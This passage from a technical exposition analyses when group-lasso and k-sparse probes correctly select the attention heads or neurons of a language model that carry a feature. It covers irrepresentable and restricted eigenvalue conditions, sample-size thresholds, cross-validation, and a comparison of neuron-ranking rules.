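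### The printed correlation bound is too weak

Liu and Zhang's correlation condition is meant to keep the leakage below one, and it does for $q = 1$. For larger $q$, it can fail when there are several relevant groups or when groups differ in size. The proof bounds the leakage by $\|\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\|_{q',q'}$ times the $\ell_{q'}$ norm of the stacked $g_k$, and assumes that this norm is one. Each $g_k$ has norm one, but stacking $s$ of them gives a vector of norm $s^{1/q'}$, which for $s > 1$ equals one only if $q = 1$. The same line of the proof omits the size weights, which are the factor $d_j^{-1/q'}$ and the factors $d_k^{1/q'}$ inside $G$.

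An example with three activations, each its own group, shows that this gap affects the theorem itself and not just its proof. Let

$$Y = x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_3 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.6\,x_2 + \sqrt{0.28}\;u ,$$

where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $u$ are uncorrelated and have variance one. Then $x_3$ also has variance one and has a correlation of 0.6 with both $x_1$ and $x_2$. It is irrelevant, since the best predictor is $x_1 + x_2$. With groups of size one, the penalty is $\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$ for every $q$, so all the estimators are the lasso. Yet the printed norm of $\Sigma_{3S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1} = (0.6,\, 0.6)$ depends on $q$:

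| $q$ | Norm in the printed condition | Printed limit | Limit with the factor $s^{1/q'}$ restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\infty$ | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 |

The printed condition rejects this design for $q = 1$ and accepts it for $q = 2$ and $q = \infty$, although the estimator is the same in all three cases. To find out which verdict is correct, we can solve the lasso problem directly. If only $x_1$ and $x_2$ are in the fit and we ignore noise, both coefficients are $1 - \lambda$ and the residual is $\lambda(x_1 + x_2)$. Its covariance with $x_3$ is $1.2\lambda$, which is above the threshold $\lambda$, so $x_3$ can't stay out. For $\lambda$ below 0.7, the solution is

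$$\hat\beta_1 = \hat\beta_2 = 1 - \tfrac{10}{7}\lambda, \qquad \hat\beta_3 = \tfrac{5}{7}\lambda .$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the coefficients are 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071, and all three activations have a covariance of exactly 0.1 with the residual. For $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 1.2 the lasso selects $x_3$ alone, and above 1.2 it selects nothing. No penalty strength gives the correct set $\{1, 2\}$. The lasso selects $x_3$ because a coefficient of 1 on $x_3$ can replace coefficients of 0.6 on both $x_1$ and $x_2$, which reduces the penalty from $1.2\lambda$ to $\lambda$.

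The theorem's other conditions hold here. $\Sigma_{SS}$ is the identity matrix, both true coefficients equal one, and $\lambda = n^{-1/4}$ satisfies the noise and signal conditions. We can meet the requirement that the largest group grows by adding an irrelevant group of about $\log n$ coordinates that is uncorrelated with everything else.

The missing size weights matter if a probe mixes groups of different sizes, such as attention heads and single neurons. In an example with $q = 2$, one relevant head has 128 orthonormal coordinates, and an irrelevant neuron has a correlation of 0.1 with the head's contribution to the label. The printed norm is 0.1, far below the limit. But the penalty weights are 11.3 for the head and 1 for the neuron, so the leakage is 1.13, which is above the limit, and the probe wrongly selects the neuron. If all groups have the same size, the weights cancel.

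For groups of equal size, it is enough to replace the limit $1 - \delta$ by $(1-\delta)/s^{1/q'}$. For $q = 2$ this is $(1-\delta)/\sqrt{s}$, and two related theorems include a similar factor. *Sparse Additive Models* (2007), which studies regression with a smooth function for each input, has $1/\sqrt{s}$ in its correlation condition. Liu and Zhang describe its conditions as more stringent than their own, but the example shows that some such factor is necessary. Nardi and Rinaldo divide by $\sqrt{\sum_{k \in S}\lambda_k^2}$, where $\lambda_k$ is the penalty weight of group $k$. With two groups of size one, the limit is 0.71, which correctly excludes the example. For six relevant heads of 128 coordinates with weights $\sqrt{128}$, however, their limit is only 0.036. It would be 0.41 if they also used the weight of the irrelevant head, so their condition is valid but much stricter than necessary.

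### Bach's condition for the group lasso

For $q = 2$, Bach avoids these bounds and works with the leakage itself. With the usual weights $\sqrt{d_j}$, the strict form of the condition is

$$\max_{j \notin S}\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j}}\,\big\|\Sigma_{jS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}u_S\big\|_2 < 1 , \qquad u_S \text{ stacks the vectors } \sqrt{d_k}\,\frac{\beta^*_k}{\|\beta^*_k\|_2},\; k \in S ,$$

where the covariances are now those of the whole distribution of examples. The weak form replaces $<$ with $\le$. Bach proves that the strict form is sufficient. If it holds, and $\lambda \to 0$ while $\lambda\sqrt n \to \infty$, the coefficients converge to $\beta^*$ and the selected groups equal the population support with probability tending to one. The weak form is necessary. If it fails, no sequence of penalty strengths achieves both, even one chosen by looking at the data, as in cross-validation.

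These results hold even when the model is misspecified, meaning that the target is not truly linear in the activations. They require independent examples, a fixed number of groups, finite fourth moments, an invertible covariance matrix for all the activations together, and some variance in the label that the activations do not explain.

The condition depends on the directions of the true coefficients but not their lengths, because the group lasso shortens each relevant group's coefficient vector along its own direction. This shortening leaves some signal along those directions unexplained, and only an irrelevant group that correlates with that signal could be wrongly selected. In the three-activation example, the value is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, so the condition fails. If the label were $x_1 - x_2 + \varepsilon$, the value would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and the lasso would select correctly from the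 same activations with the same relevant set.

In larger groups, the direction of the coefficient vector can vary continuously. For example, three heads with 128 orthonormal coordinates each could replace the three activations, with every coordinate of head 3 having a correlation of 0.6 with the matching coordinates of heads 1 and 2. The value in Bach's condition is then $1.2\cos(\varphi/2)$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the coefficient vectors of heads 1 and 2. The group lasso selects the right heads if this angle is more than about 67 degrees, and fails if it is less. Two random directions in 128 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the value for them is about 0.85. Group selection can therefore succeed where a lasso on single activations with the same correlations would fail, but only if the label does not depend on heads 1 and 2 in similar ways.

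We cannot check the condition without knowing $\beta^*$. Bach also gives a stricter version that covers every possible set of directions, so it depends only on the covariances and $S$. Its value is 1.2 in the three-activation example, whatever the signs of the coefficients. No formula gives the exact worst case over directions for larger groups, but Bach derives upper bounds, including a sum of matrix norms.

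The strict and weak forms differ only in the borderline case, when the value is exactly one. For groups of size one, a direction is just a sign, which the estimate eventually gets right and keeps, and the strict form is necessary as well. In larger groups, the estimated direction keeps changing slightly as data arrive, and these changes can decide a borderline case either way.

If we care only about the groups and not the coefficients, we can let $\lambda$ settle at a positive value instead of shrinking to zero. Bach shows that the selection may then be correct even though the weak form fails, while the coefficients remain too small. This does not help in the three-activation example, where $x_3$ is in the solution for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.2.

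Noise can occasionally lead to selecting the right groups. If $\lambda$ shrinks exactly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the noise in $c_j$ stays comparable with the threshold, and Bach derives the limiting probability of correct selection. In the three-activation example, $x_3$ stays out only if noise cancels some of the leakage. Bach's formula gives a probability of about 41% for the best choice of $\lambda$, and more data do not raise it.

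Bach calls the result "rather disappointing" for practical group selection. When the number of activations is fixed, fitting ordinary least squares and then discarding the groups with small coefficients is also consistent, as long as the covariance matrix is invertible. But that method requires more examples than activations, and someone has to choose the cutoff.

### Too many groups, and a second step to remove them

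In the three-activation example, a small penalty leads the lasso to select both relevant activations and one irrelevant one. Wei and Huang (2010), in *Consistent group selection in high-dimensional linear regression*, conclude that the group lasso also tends to select too many groups and is in general not selection consistent. Their bound on the number of selected groups requires the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix for any moderately large collection of groups to lie between two positive constants, but it does not require an irrepresentable condition. If $\bar c$ is the ratio of the upper constant to the lower one and all groups have the same size, then a sufficiently strong penalty selects at most $(2 + 4\bar c)s$ groups, or $6s$ in the best case, with probability tending to one. The selection also includes every group whose coefficient vector is longer than a certain threshold.

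A second step can then remove the irrelevant groups. In *Estimation Consistency of the Group Lasso and its Applications*, Liu and Zhang (2009) prove that the group lasso's coefficients converge to the true ones under a mild condition, and they bound the number of variables it selects. They do not claim that the group lasso itself selects correctly. They then apply the nonnegative garrote, which multiplies the initial coefficients by non-negative factors and penalises the sum of the factors, so that some factors become zero. The combined procedure is consistent for both coefficients and selection, even if the number of groups and their sizes grow with the data.

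In the three-activation example, the garrote starts from coefficients of 0.857, 0.857 and 0.071. An activation with a small initial coefficient needs a large factor to have any effect, so using it incurs a large penalty. With a new penalty of strength $\mu$, the threshold for $x_3$ is $\mu/0.071 = 14\mu$. The leftover signal from $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a covariance with $x_3$ of only $1.2\mu/0.857 = 1.4\mu$, which is below the threshold, so $x_3$ drops out. Wei and Huang prove a similar result for a second group lasso whose weights come from the first.

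### How many examples exact selection takes

None of these results shows whether grouping saves data. Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Support union recovery in high-dimensional multivariate regression*, criticise Liu and Zhang's analysis for giving the same rates for $q = 1$ as for larger $q$. The rates are the same because the last step of the witness proof requires $\lambda$ to exceed the noise in the worst coordinate. But for $q = 2$, the dropping rule depends only on the root mean square of the noise over the group.

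The difference can be large. Suppose that all 4,096 columns in the French example are orthonormal and that there are 8,000 texts. The largest noise correlation in any coordinate is about $0.041\sigma$, whereas the largest root mean square over a head is about $0.013\sigma$. To have an even chance of selection, a relevant head has to explain variance of about $0.2\sigma^2$ with $\lambda$ at the higher level, but only about $0.004\sigma^2$ with $\lambda$ at the lower level.

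Obozinski and colleagues obtain precise sample sizes for the multi-task problem, where a group consists of one neuron's coefficients for $K$ labels. They draw the activations from a Gaussian distribution and assume an irrepresentable condition that does not depend on the coefficients: when we predict an irrelevant neuron from the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to at most $1 - \gamma$, for some $\gamma > 0$. If all activations are independent with variance one, and the weakest relevant neuron is strong enough, the group lasso switches from almost certain failure to almost certain success at

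$$n \approx 2\,\psi(B^*)\log(p - s) .$$

The quantity $\psi$ is the largest eigenvalue of $Z^\top\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}Z$, where each row of $Z$ is one relevant neuron's vector of $K$ coefficients, scaled to length one. With a single label and independent activations, $\psi = s$, so the threshold for 10 relevant neurons out of 524,000 is about 263 examples. With correlated activations, $\gamma = 0.2$ and the same $\psi$, guaranteeing success can take up to $1/\gamma^2 = 25$ times as many examples, or almost 6,600.

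Extra labels help only if they use the neurons in different ways. If the coefficients are the same for all $K$ labels, $\psi$ is still $s$, and the group lasso needs as many examples as it would with one label. This is because the main difficulty in high dimensions is interference among the many activations, which is the same for every label, rather than noise, which is fresh for each label and could average out. In the best case, the columns of $Z$ are orthogonal and of equal length, and $\psi$ falls to $s/K$. With two labels, this happens if half of the relevant neurons push both labels the same way and the other half push them in opposite ways, with equal strength. When the relevant neurons are uncorrelated, the group lasso never needs more examples than separate lassos for each label, but with correlated neurons it sometimes does.

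For $q = \infty$ the risk is greater. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, study two regressions with $s$ relevant activations each, of which a fraction $\alpha$ is common to both. The activations are again independent and Gaussian, though each regression has its own design matrix. If the shared coefficients have nearly equal absolute values in the two regressions, the threshold is

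$$n \approx (4 - 3\alpha)\,s\log\big(p - (2-\alpha)s\big) ,$$

compared with $2s\log(p-s)$ for separate lassos. The penalty saves data only if more than two thirds of the relevant activations are shared. If the shared coefficients differ by more than $\lambda$ in absolute value, the factor $4 - 3\alpha$ rises to at least $4 - 2\alpha$, and the advantage disappears even when all activations are shared.

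The table gives the number of examples as a multiple of $s \log p$, for $s$ much smaller than $p$. The range for $q = 2$ follows from the formula for $\psi$ and depends on the directions of the coefficients.

| Shared fraction $\alpha$ | Separate lassos | $q = 2$ | $q = \infty$, equal magnitudes | $q = \infty$, unequal magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1.33 to 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
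| 1/2 | 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Negahban and Wainwright tested their formula on simulated problems with 128, 256 and 512 activations, of which a tenth were relevant to each regression. The probability of success rose sharply near the predicted number of examples, even in the smallest problems.

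## Guarantees for coefficients and predictions

A probe that wrongly keeps an extra head may still predict well, and its coefficients on that head may be close to zero. Guarantees for prediction error and for the distance between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta^*$ hold for many sets of activations on which exact selection fails.

### The restricted eigenvalue condition

Nobody can estimate coefficients if two very different coefficient vectors give the same predictions. With more columns than examples, this always happens for some pair, because some nonzero vector $\gamma$ satisfies $X\gamma = 0$. The restricted eigenvalue condition excludes it only for differences $\gamma$ that lie mostly in a few groups. For $q = 2$, Liu and Zhang require a constant $\kappa > 0$ such that

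$$\frac1n\|X\gamma\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \kappa^2 \sum_{j \in J}\|\gamma_j\|_2^2$$

for every set $J$ of at most $s$ groups and every $\gamma$ with

$$\sum_{j \notin J}\sqrt{d_j}\,\|\gamma_j\|_2 \;\le\; 3\sum_{j \in J}\sqrt{d_j}\,\|\gamma_j\|_2 .$$

The factor 3 comes from the estimator. Let $\Delta = \hat\beta - \beta^*$. The penalised objective is no higher at $\hat\beta$ than at $\beta^*$, and if $\lambda$ is at least twice the largest correlation between the noise and any column, rearranging gives

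$$\frac1n\|X\Delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^p \sqrt{d_j}\,\|\Delta_j\|_2 \;\le\; 4\lambda\sum_{j \in S}\sqrt{d_j}\,\|\Delta_j\|_2 .$$

Subtracting the relevant groups' share from both sides shows that $\Delta$ satisfies the restriction with $J = S$. A vector that violates the restriction cannot be the error of the estimate, so it doesn't matter if adding it to the coefficients leaves the predictions unchanged.

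The three-activation example from the previous section meets this condition with $\kappa^2 \approx 0.19$, even though no penalty strength selects the right set. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the mean squared difference between the lasso's predictions and the ideal ones is only 0.021, compared with a signal variance of 2. This error and the error in the coefficients go to zero as $\lambda$ does.

For the lasso, *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) shows that the irrepresentable condition implies the compatibility condition, which is slightly weaker than the restricted eigenvalue condition. The example proves that the converse is false. Van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009) report in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* that the compatibility and restricted eigenvalue conditions both allow a fairly general class of design matrices.

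They still exclude some cases that matter for probes. If two heads have identical outputs, a vector $\gamma$ with opposite coefficients on them gives $X\gamma = 0$, so $\kappa = 0$. Two single activations with a correlation of 0.89, like heads 4 and 17 in the French example, limit $\kappa^2$ to at most 0.11 if $s$ is at least 2. The condition also fails whenever $s$ groups together have more columns than there are examples.

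### Rates, and what they give for 32 heads

The rates of Liu and Zhang assume the linear model with independent Gaussian noise, $s$ relevant groups and the restricted eigenvalue condition. They do not require the true coefficients to exceed any minimum size. With $\lambda = A\sigma\sqrt{\log m/n}$ and $A > 2\sqrt2$, the following bounds hold with probability at least $1 - m^{1 - A^2/8}$:

$$\frac1n\|X\hat\beta - X\beta^*\|_2^2 \le \frac{9A^2\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{s\bar d\log m}{n}, \qquad \|\hat\beta - \beta^*\|_1 \le \frac{12A\sigma}{\kappa^2}\, s\bar d\,\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{n}} .$$

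The published second bound has $A^2\sigma^2$, but the derivation gives $A\sigma$. The prediction error here is an average over the texts used for fitting and excludes label noise.

Suppose that there are 32 heads of 128 dimensions, as in the French example, and that three of them are relevant. A researcher has 10,000 texts, and the label has variance 1, with half of that variance due to noise. Assume also that all columns are orthonormal, a favorable case that gives $\kappa = 1$. The factor $s\bar d\log m/n$ is then 0.32, but the constant $9A^2$ is more than 72, so the bound on the prediction error is about 11.5. Predicting the average label for every text would give an error of 0.5. The bound on the coefficients is about 266, although the absolute values of the true coefficients add up to at most 14.

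Even these figures are optimistic, because at $A^2 = 8$ the guaranteed probability is zero. For 95% the constant has to be about 98.

The main problem is again that $\lambda$ depends on the noise in the worst coordinate, which makes the threshold for a whole head, $\lambda\sqrt{128}$, about 0.65. If the three heads contribute equally, each one's correlations with the label have a Euclidean norm of only about 0.41, so the probe would select no heads.

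Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity*, set the threshold for $q = 2$ by the length of the noise vector in each group instead. If $\lambda_j$ is the complete penalty weight of group $j$, in place of $\lambda\sqrt{d_j}$, their bound on the prediction error is $(16/\kappa^2)\sum_{j \in S}\lambda_j^2$. They also prove a bound of $4\max_j\lambda_j\sum_j\|\beta^*_j\|_2$ that needs no condition on the design matrix. For three equally strong heads, the results are:

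| Bound | Threshold for a head | Bound at $n = 10{,}000$ | Examples needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang | 0.65 | 11.5 | 1.15 million |
| Lounici and colleagues, restricted eigenvalue | 0.21 | 2.1 | 207,000 |
| Lounici and colleagues, no design condition | 0.21 | 1.0 | 1.03 million |

The bounds in the last two rows hold with a probability of about 94%. The third bound is lower than the second at this sample size, but it shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$. All three bounds are still higher than the error from predicting the average. With a threshold of 0.21, the actual error in this orthonormal case would be about 0.13, so the second bound is about 16 times too high. Such theorems show how the error scales with $n$, $s$ and $d$, but a researcher can't use them to determine whether 10,000 texts are enough.

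### When grouping helps

Huang and Zhang (2010), in *The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, compare how fast the two methods learn the coefficients. For groups of equal size $d$, and leaving out constants, the squared error $\|\hat\beta - \beta^*\|_2^2$ is of order

$$\frac{s(d + \log p)}{n} \ \text{ for the group lasso,} \qquad \frac{\|\beta^*\|_0\log m}{n} \ \text{ for the lasso,}$$

where $\|\beta^*\|_0$ is the number of nonzero coefficients. The lasso has to find each coefficient among $m$ candidates, which costs a factor of $\log m$ every time. The group lasso pays $\log p$ once per group, and then a constant amount for each coordinate in it. The result requires a condition on the eigenvalues of small collections of groups. It allows any independent noise with sub-Gaussian tails.

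With 32 heads, the group lasso's rate is 0.04. The lasso's rate is 0.32 if all 384 coefficients in the three relevant heads are nonzero. The group lasso's rate includes all 384 even when some are zero, so the lasso has the better rate if fewer than about 47 of them, or 16 per head, are nonzero.

Huang and Zhang confirmed in simulations that the group lasso can estimate coefficients more accurately than the lasso when the groups match the nonzero coefficients, and less accurately when they don't. The simulations used 192 examples, 512 columns and 64 nonzero coefficients. The error was the distance between the estimated and true coefficient vectors, divided by the length of the true vector. In one run, with groups of four that matched the nonzero coefficients exactly, the error was 0.04 for the group lasso and 0.34 for the lasso. With groups of 16 in which only a quarter of the coefficients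 were nonzero, it was 0.67 for the group lasso and 0.36 for the lasso.

Unequal group sizes can also hurt the group lasso. In another simulation, half of the 64 groups were large and half had a single column. When all four relevant groups were single columns, the group lasso did worse than the lasso. A probe that uses both whole heads and individual neurons as groups could have the same problem.

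A better upper bound for the group lasso does not prove that the lasso does worse, so Lounici and colleagues also derive a lower bound for the lasso. They consider $K$ labels that all depend on the same $s$ of $m$ neurons, with orthogonal columns and sufficiently large coefficients. The lasso's prediction error per label is then at least $2\sigma^2 s\log(mK)/n$, however many labels there are. The group lasso's is at most $128\sigma^2(s/n)(1 + A\log m/K)$ for a constant $A > 5/2$, so the number of neurons hardly matters once $K$ is well above $\log m$, which is about 13 for 524,000 neurons. Because of the constants, however, the lasso's lower bound exceeds the group lasso's upper bound only if $\log(mK)$ is greater than 64, which is far beyond the size of any network. The bounds therefore show only that the group lasso's error scales better, and the evidence for its advantage at realistic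 sizes comes from simulations.

### When the true function is not linear

Let $f^*$ be the vector of expected labels given the activations, which no longer has to equal $X\beta^*$ for any $\beta^*$. An oracle inequality compares the probe with the best choice that someone who knew $f^*$ could make. Liu and Zhang prove that for any $\delta > 0$, with the same $\lambda$ and probability as before,

$$\frac1n\|f^* - X\hat\beta\|_2^2 \le (1+\delta)\min_{|S(\beta)| \le s'}\left\{\frac1n\|f^* - X\beta\|_2^2 + \frac{C(\delta)A^2\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\cdot\frac{\bar d\,|S(\beta)|\log m}{n}\right\},$$

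where $S(\beta)$ is the set of groups that $\beta$ uses, $s'$ is a limit on their number, and $C(\delta)$ depends only on $\delta$. The first term in the braces is the error of approximating $f^*$ with a few groups, and the second is the cost of estimating their coefficients. If some sparse vector has an approximation error no larger than its estimation cost, up to a constant, the rate is the same as under a true linear model.

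The noise around $f^*$ must still be Gaussian with constant variance. The restricted eigenvalue condition becomes stricter because its factor 3 changes to $2 + 3/\delta$, which is 32 for $\delta = 0.1$. A guarantee closer to the best approximation therefore requires a stronger condition on the activations. The inequality also doesn't determine which groups the probe selects. Several quite different sets of heads might approximate $f^*$ about equally well, and the probe can satisfy the inequality with any of them.

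Persistence needs the fewest assumptions. It applies to the version of the estimator that minimises squared error subject to $\sum_j d_j^{1/q'}\|\beta_j\|_q \le L$. This estimator is persistent if its risk $R(\beta)$, the expected squared error on a new text, approaches that of the best predictor satisfying the same constraint. Liu and Zhang prove this for $L$ growing more slowly than $(n/\log n)^{1/4}$, without assuming a linear model, sparsity, Gaussian noise or a restricted eigenvalue condition. They do assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that products of the variables do not have heavy tails.

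The proof uses the fact that, for a given $\beta$, the risk depends only on the covariances among the label and the activations. If every sample covariance is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, then the error on the sample is within $\epsilon(1 + L)^2$ of the risk for every allowed $\beta$. The fitted predictor's risk is therefore at most $2\epsilon(1+L)^2$ above that of the best allowed predictor.

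The theorem allows $m$ to grow almost exponentially in $n$, but the printed proof works only if $m$ grows like a power of $n$, because the largest covariance error is of order $\sqrt{\log m/n}$, not $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. For the lasso with bounded inputs and a true linear model, *Assumptionless Consistency of the Lasso* (Chatterjee, 2013) gives the limit as $(n/\log m)^{1/4}$.

In the example with 32 heads, $L$ has to be about 14 to include the true coefficients. With this $L$, a covariance error of 0.01, which is typical for a single pair of columns with 10,000 texts, allows an excess risk of 4.4. Persistence concerns performance in very large samples relative to the best predictor within the limit, which may itself be poor.

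### Held-out accuracy and the choice of λ

Researchers can measure a probe's accuracy to within about two percentage points by testing it on 2,000 new texts, without using any of these bounds. They can't check the selected groups this way, because the new texts have labels but no list of the correct heads. Chatterjee similarly notes about his theorem that a small prediction error settles the question of accuracy but not of interpretation.

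The distinction matters because most people choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They divide the examples into, say, five parts, fit the probe on four, measure its error on the fifth, and repeat so that each part is left out once. They then use the $\lambda$ with the lowest average error.

Choosing the lasso's penalty on held-out data works well for prediction. *On Cross-Validated Lasso* (Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov, 2016) shows that the lasso's error is then within a small logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. *High-dimensional variable selection* (2007) proves that the lasso remains persistent when the strength of its constraint is chosen this way, and *Risk Consistency of Cross-Validation with Lasso-Type Procedures* (Homrighausen and McDonald, 2013) extends such results to the group lasso.

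Homrighausen and McDonald offer no guarantee for selection, because earlier work by Shao implies that cross-validation is inconsistent for selection in general, although they report good performance in simulations. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) cites a more specific result that choosing $\lambda$ for prediction accuracy does not consistently recover the correct variables even if the columns are orthogonal, so the failure does not require correlated activations.

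This happens because $\lambda$ controls both which groups are selected and how much their coefficients shrink. A high $\lambda$ excludes irrelevant groups but also shrinks the coefficients of relevant ones, which makes predictions less accurate. An irrelevant group that barely passes the threshold gets tiny coefficients and does little harm. The lowest prediction error therefore occurs at a $\lambda$ that includes some irrelevant groups.

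In the orthonormal example with three equally strong heads and 10,000 texts, the best threshold for prediction is about 0.074. It keeps the three relevant heads and about 25 of the 29 irrelevant ones, and the expected squared error on new texts is 0.53, of which 0.50 is noise. Raising the threshold to 0.10 removes all the irrelevant heads but increases the error to 0.54. Cross-validation would therefore tend to select a probe with about 28 heads over one with exactly the right three. More data would not help, because the thresholds and the noise in the estimates shrink together. The number of irrelevant heads kept would rise slightly, to about 27.

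The researcher can fix this by using $\lambda$ only to choose heads and then refitting the chosen heads by ordinary least squares. The three correct heads then give an error of 0.52, and each irrelevant head adds at least 0.006 to it, so cross-validating the refitted probes would favour the right set in this example.

Cross-validation needs more care with the two-step methods from the previous section, whose second penalty depends on first-step coefficients. *On the use of cross-validation for the calibration of the adaptive lasso* (2020) describes simulations of a two-step lasso in which the error estimated by simple cross-validation fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, and the method selected too many variables. If the first step uses all the examples, its coefficients already contain information about the held-out labels. A nested scheme, which repeats the first step without the held-out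 part, gave nearly optimal predictions.

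## How sparse probing is done on language models

The usual sparse probe of a language model allows only a small number $k$ of nonzero coefficients, and the researcher picks the $k$ coordinates with a quick score or a search. It has no group penalty, so the theorems on ℓ1-ℓq penalties don't directly cover it, although some of the selection rules are closely related to the lasso.

### Ranking neurons with penalised probes

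Around 2019, several researchers began using penalised probes to rank neurons. They trained a linear classifier on all the neurons, then sorted the neurons by the absolute value of their coefficients. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues describes three versions from that year, which differ only in the penalty. A lasso penalty gives most neurons a coefficient of zero and leaves a few specialised ones. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) points out that this suits concepts that a few focused neurons have learned. According to the survey, a ridge penalty encourages "grouping" and so finds neurons that are jointly responsible for a concept. The elastic net adds the two penalties to find both kinds of neuron.

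If two neurons have identical outputs, the lasso penalty is the same however the coefficient is divided between them, whereas ridge and the elastic net give each neuron half, because $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest for a fixed sum when $a = b$. Correlated neurons therefore end up near each other in the ranking. This grouping differs from that of a group penalty because the researcher doesn't define the groups beforehand, and no term in the penalty keeps or drops them as units. Ridge also drops no neurons, so the researcher still has to choose a cutoff.

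The rankings also depend on the scale of the activations. A neuron with activations ten times smaller needs a coefficient ten times larger for the same effect, and the variance of neurons differs greatly between layers. One remedy from 2021, mentioned in the survey, is to standardise every neuron before fitting the probe.

### A k-sparse probe, step by step

Gurnee and colleagues set the pattern for current practice in 2023. For each feature and each layer of a model, their procedure was:

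1. Collect text in which some tokens have the feature and others do not, and label the tokens.
2. Run the model and record the activations of the layer's neurons at those tokens.
3. Keep the 1,024 neurons whose average activation differs most between the two classes.
4. Choose $k$ of these neurons by one of several rules.
5. Fit a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons alone, with extra weight on the rarer class.
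6. Measure the F1 score on held-out tokens.

Precision $P$ is the fraction of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall $R$ is the fraction of actual positives that it finds. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$. If a fifth of the tokens have the feature, a probe that always predicts positive has an F1 score of 0.33.

The choice of negative examples in step 1 determines what the probe can distinguish. If the only negatives for "is a politician" are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person's name will score well. For compound words such as "social security", the researchers used 2,000 sequences that ended in the full phrase, 4,000 that ended in "social" plus some other word, and 4,000 that ended in another word plus "security". Even with careful sampling, a high score can be misleading. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles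 accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw counts. Most of the rest were on section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

### Rules for choosing the neurons

The simplest rule ranks neurons by mean difference, the same score as in step 3. It has a close connection to the lasso. For labels of 0 and 1, with $n_1$ positive and $n_0$ negative examples, the covariance between neuron $j$ and the label is

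$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_{ij}-\bar x_j)(y_i - \bar y) = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n^2}\,\big(\bar x_j^{(1)} - \bar x_j^{(0)}\big),$$

where $\bar x_j^{(1)}$ and $\bar x_j^{(0)}$ are the neuron's averages in the two classes. The neuron with the largest mean difference is therefore the first to enter a lasso probe as $\lambda$ falls, provided that nobody has rescaled the columns. This also holds for logistic regression, because a probe with no active neurons assigns every example the average label as its probability. After the first neuron enters, the lasso looks at correlations with what is still unexplained, while the mean-difference ranking keeps using the original labels.

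A mean difference also does not account for noise. In the French example, head 17 outputs $z$ and head 4 outputs $z + v$, where $v$ is unrelated to the language. The two heads have the same mean difference, but head 17 predicts the language better. The F-statistic, another rule in the comparison, corrects this by comparing the variance between the classes with the variance within them.

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, whatever the shape of the relationship. Gurnee and colleagues estimated it for each neuron from the distances between neighbouring data points. Mutual information can detect a neuron that is strongly positive or strongly negative in French text and near zero in English. A linear probe could hardly use that neuron alone, though, because no single threshold separates the two languages.

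The remaining three rules consider neurons together. The ℓ1 rule fits a lasso-penalised logistic regression to all the candidates and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest absolute coefficients. Adaptive thresholding starts from a large set and repeatedly refits an elastic-net probe, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest coefficients. Refitting matters because removing a neuron can change the coefficients of neurons correlated with it, but a neuron dropped early cannot return. Optimal search looks for the set of $k$ neurons with the lowest training loss, using an algorithm that can prove no other set of candidates does better. Because the number of possible sets grows very fast (50 neurons already give about 537 million sets of eight), Gurnee and colleagues ran the search on only the top 50 neurons by mean difference and stopped it after a minute.

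The table shows F1 scores on held-out data, averaged over models and features, using the best layer for each. The comparison did not include adaptive thresholding.

| Rule | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
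| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| ℓ1 coefficients | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Apart from random choice, the rules differ by at most 0.02. Optimal search does worse than the ℓ1 rule at $k = 8$, which is possible because it often ran out of time and chose from far fewer candidates.

Which rule does better also depends on the data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) repeated the comparison between mean difference and ℓ1 coefficients on data with correlated concepts. The ℓ1 rule was better for small $k$, and mean difference generally overtook it between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. In the table above, by contrast, mean difference is ahead for $k = 1$ and behind for $k = 8$.

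### Neurons that predict only together

Rules with similar F1 scores can still choose different neurons, or the wrong ones. In the three-activation example from the section on exact selection, the label is $x_1 + x_2$ plus noise, and the irrelevant $x_3$ has a correlation of 0.6 with both $x_1$ and $x_2$. With squared error, we can work out what each rule would choose given unlimited data.

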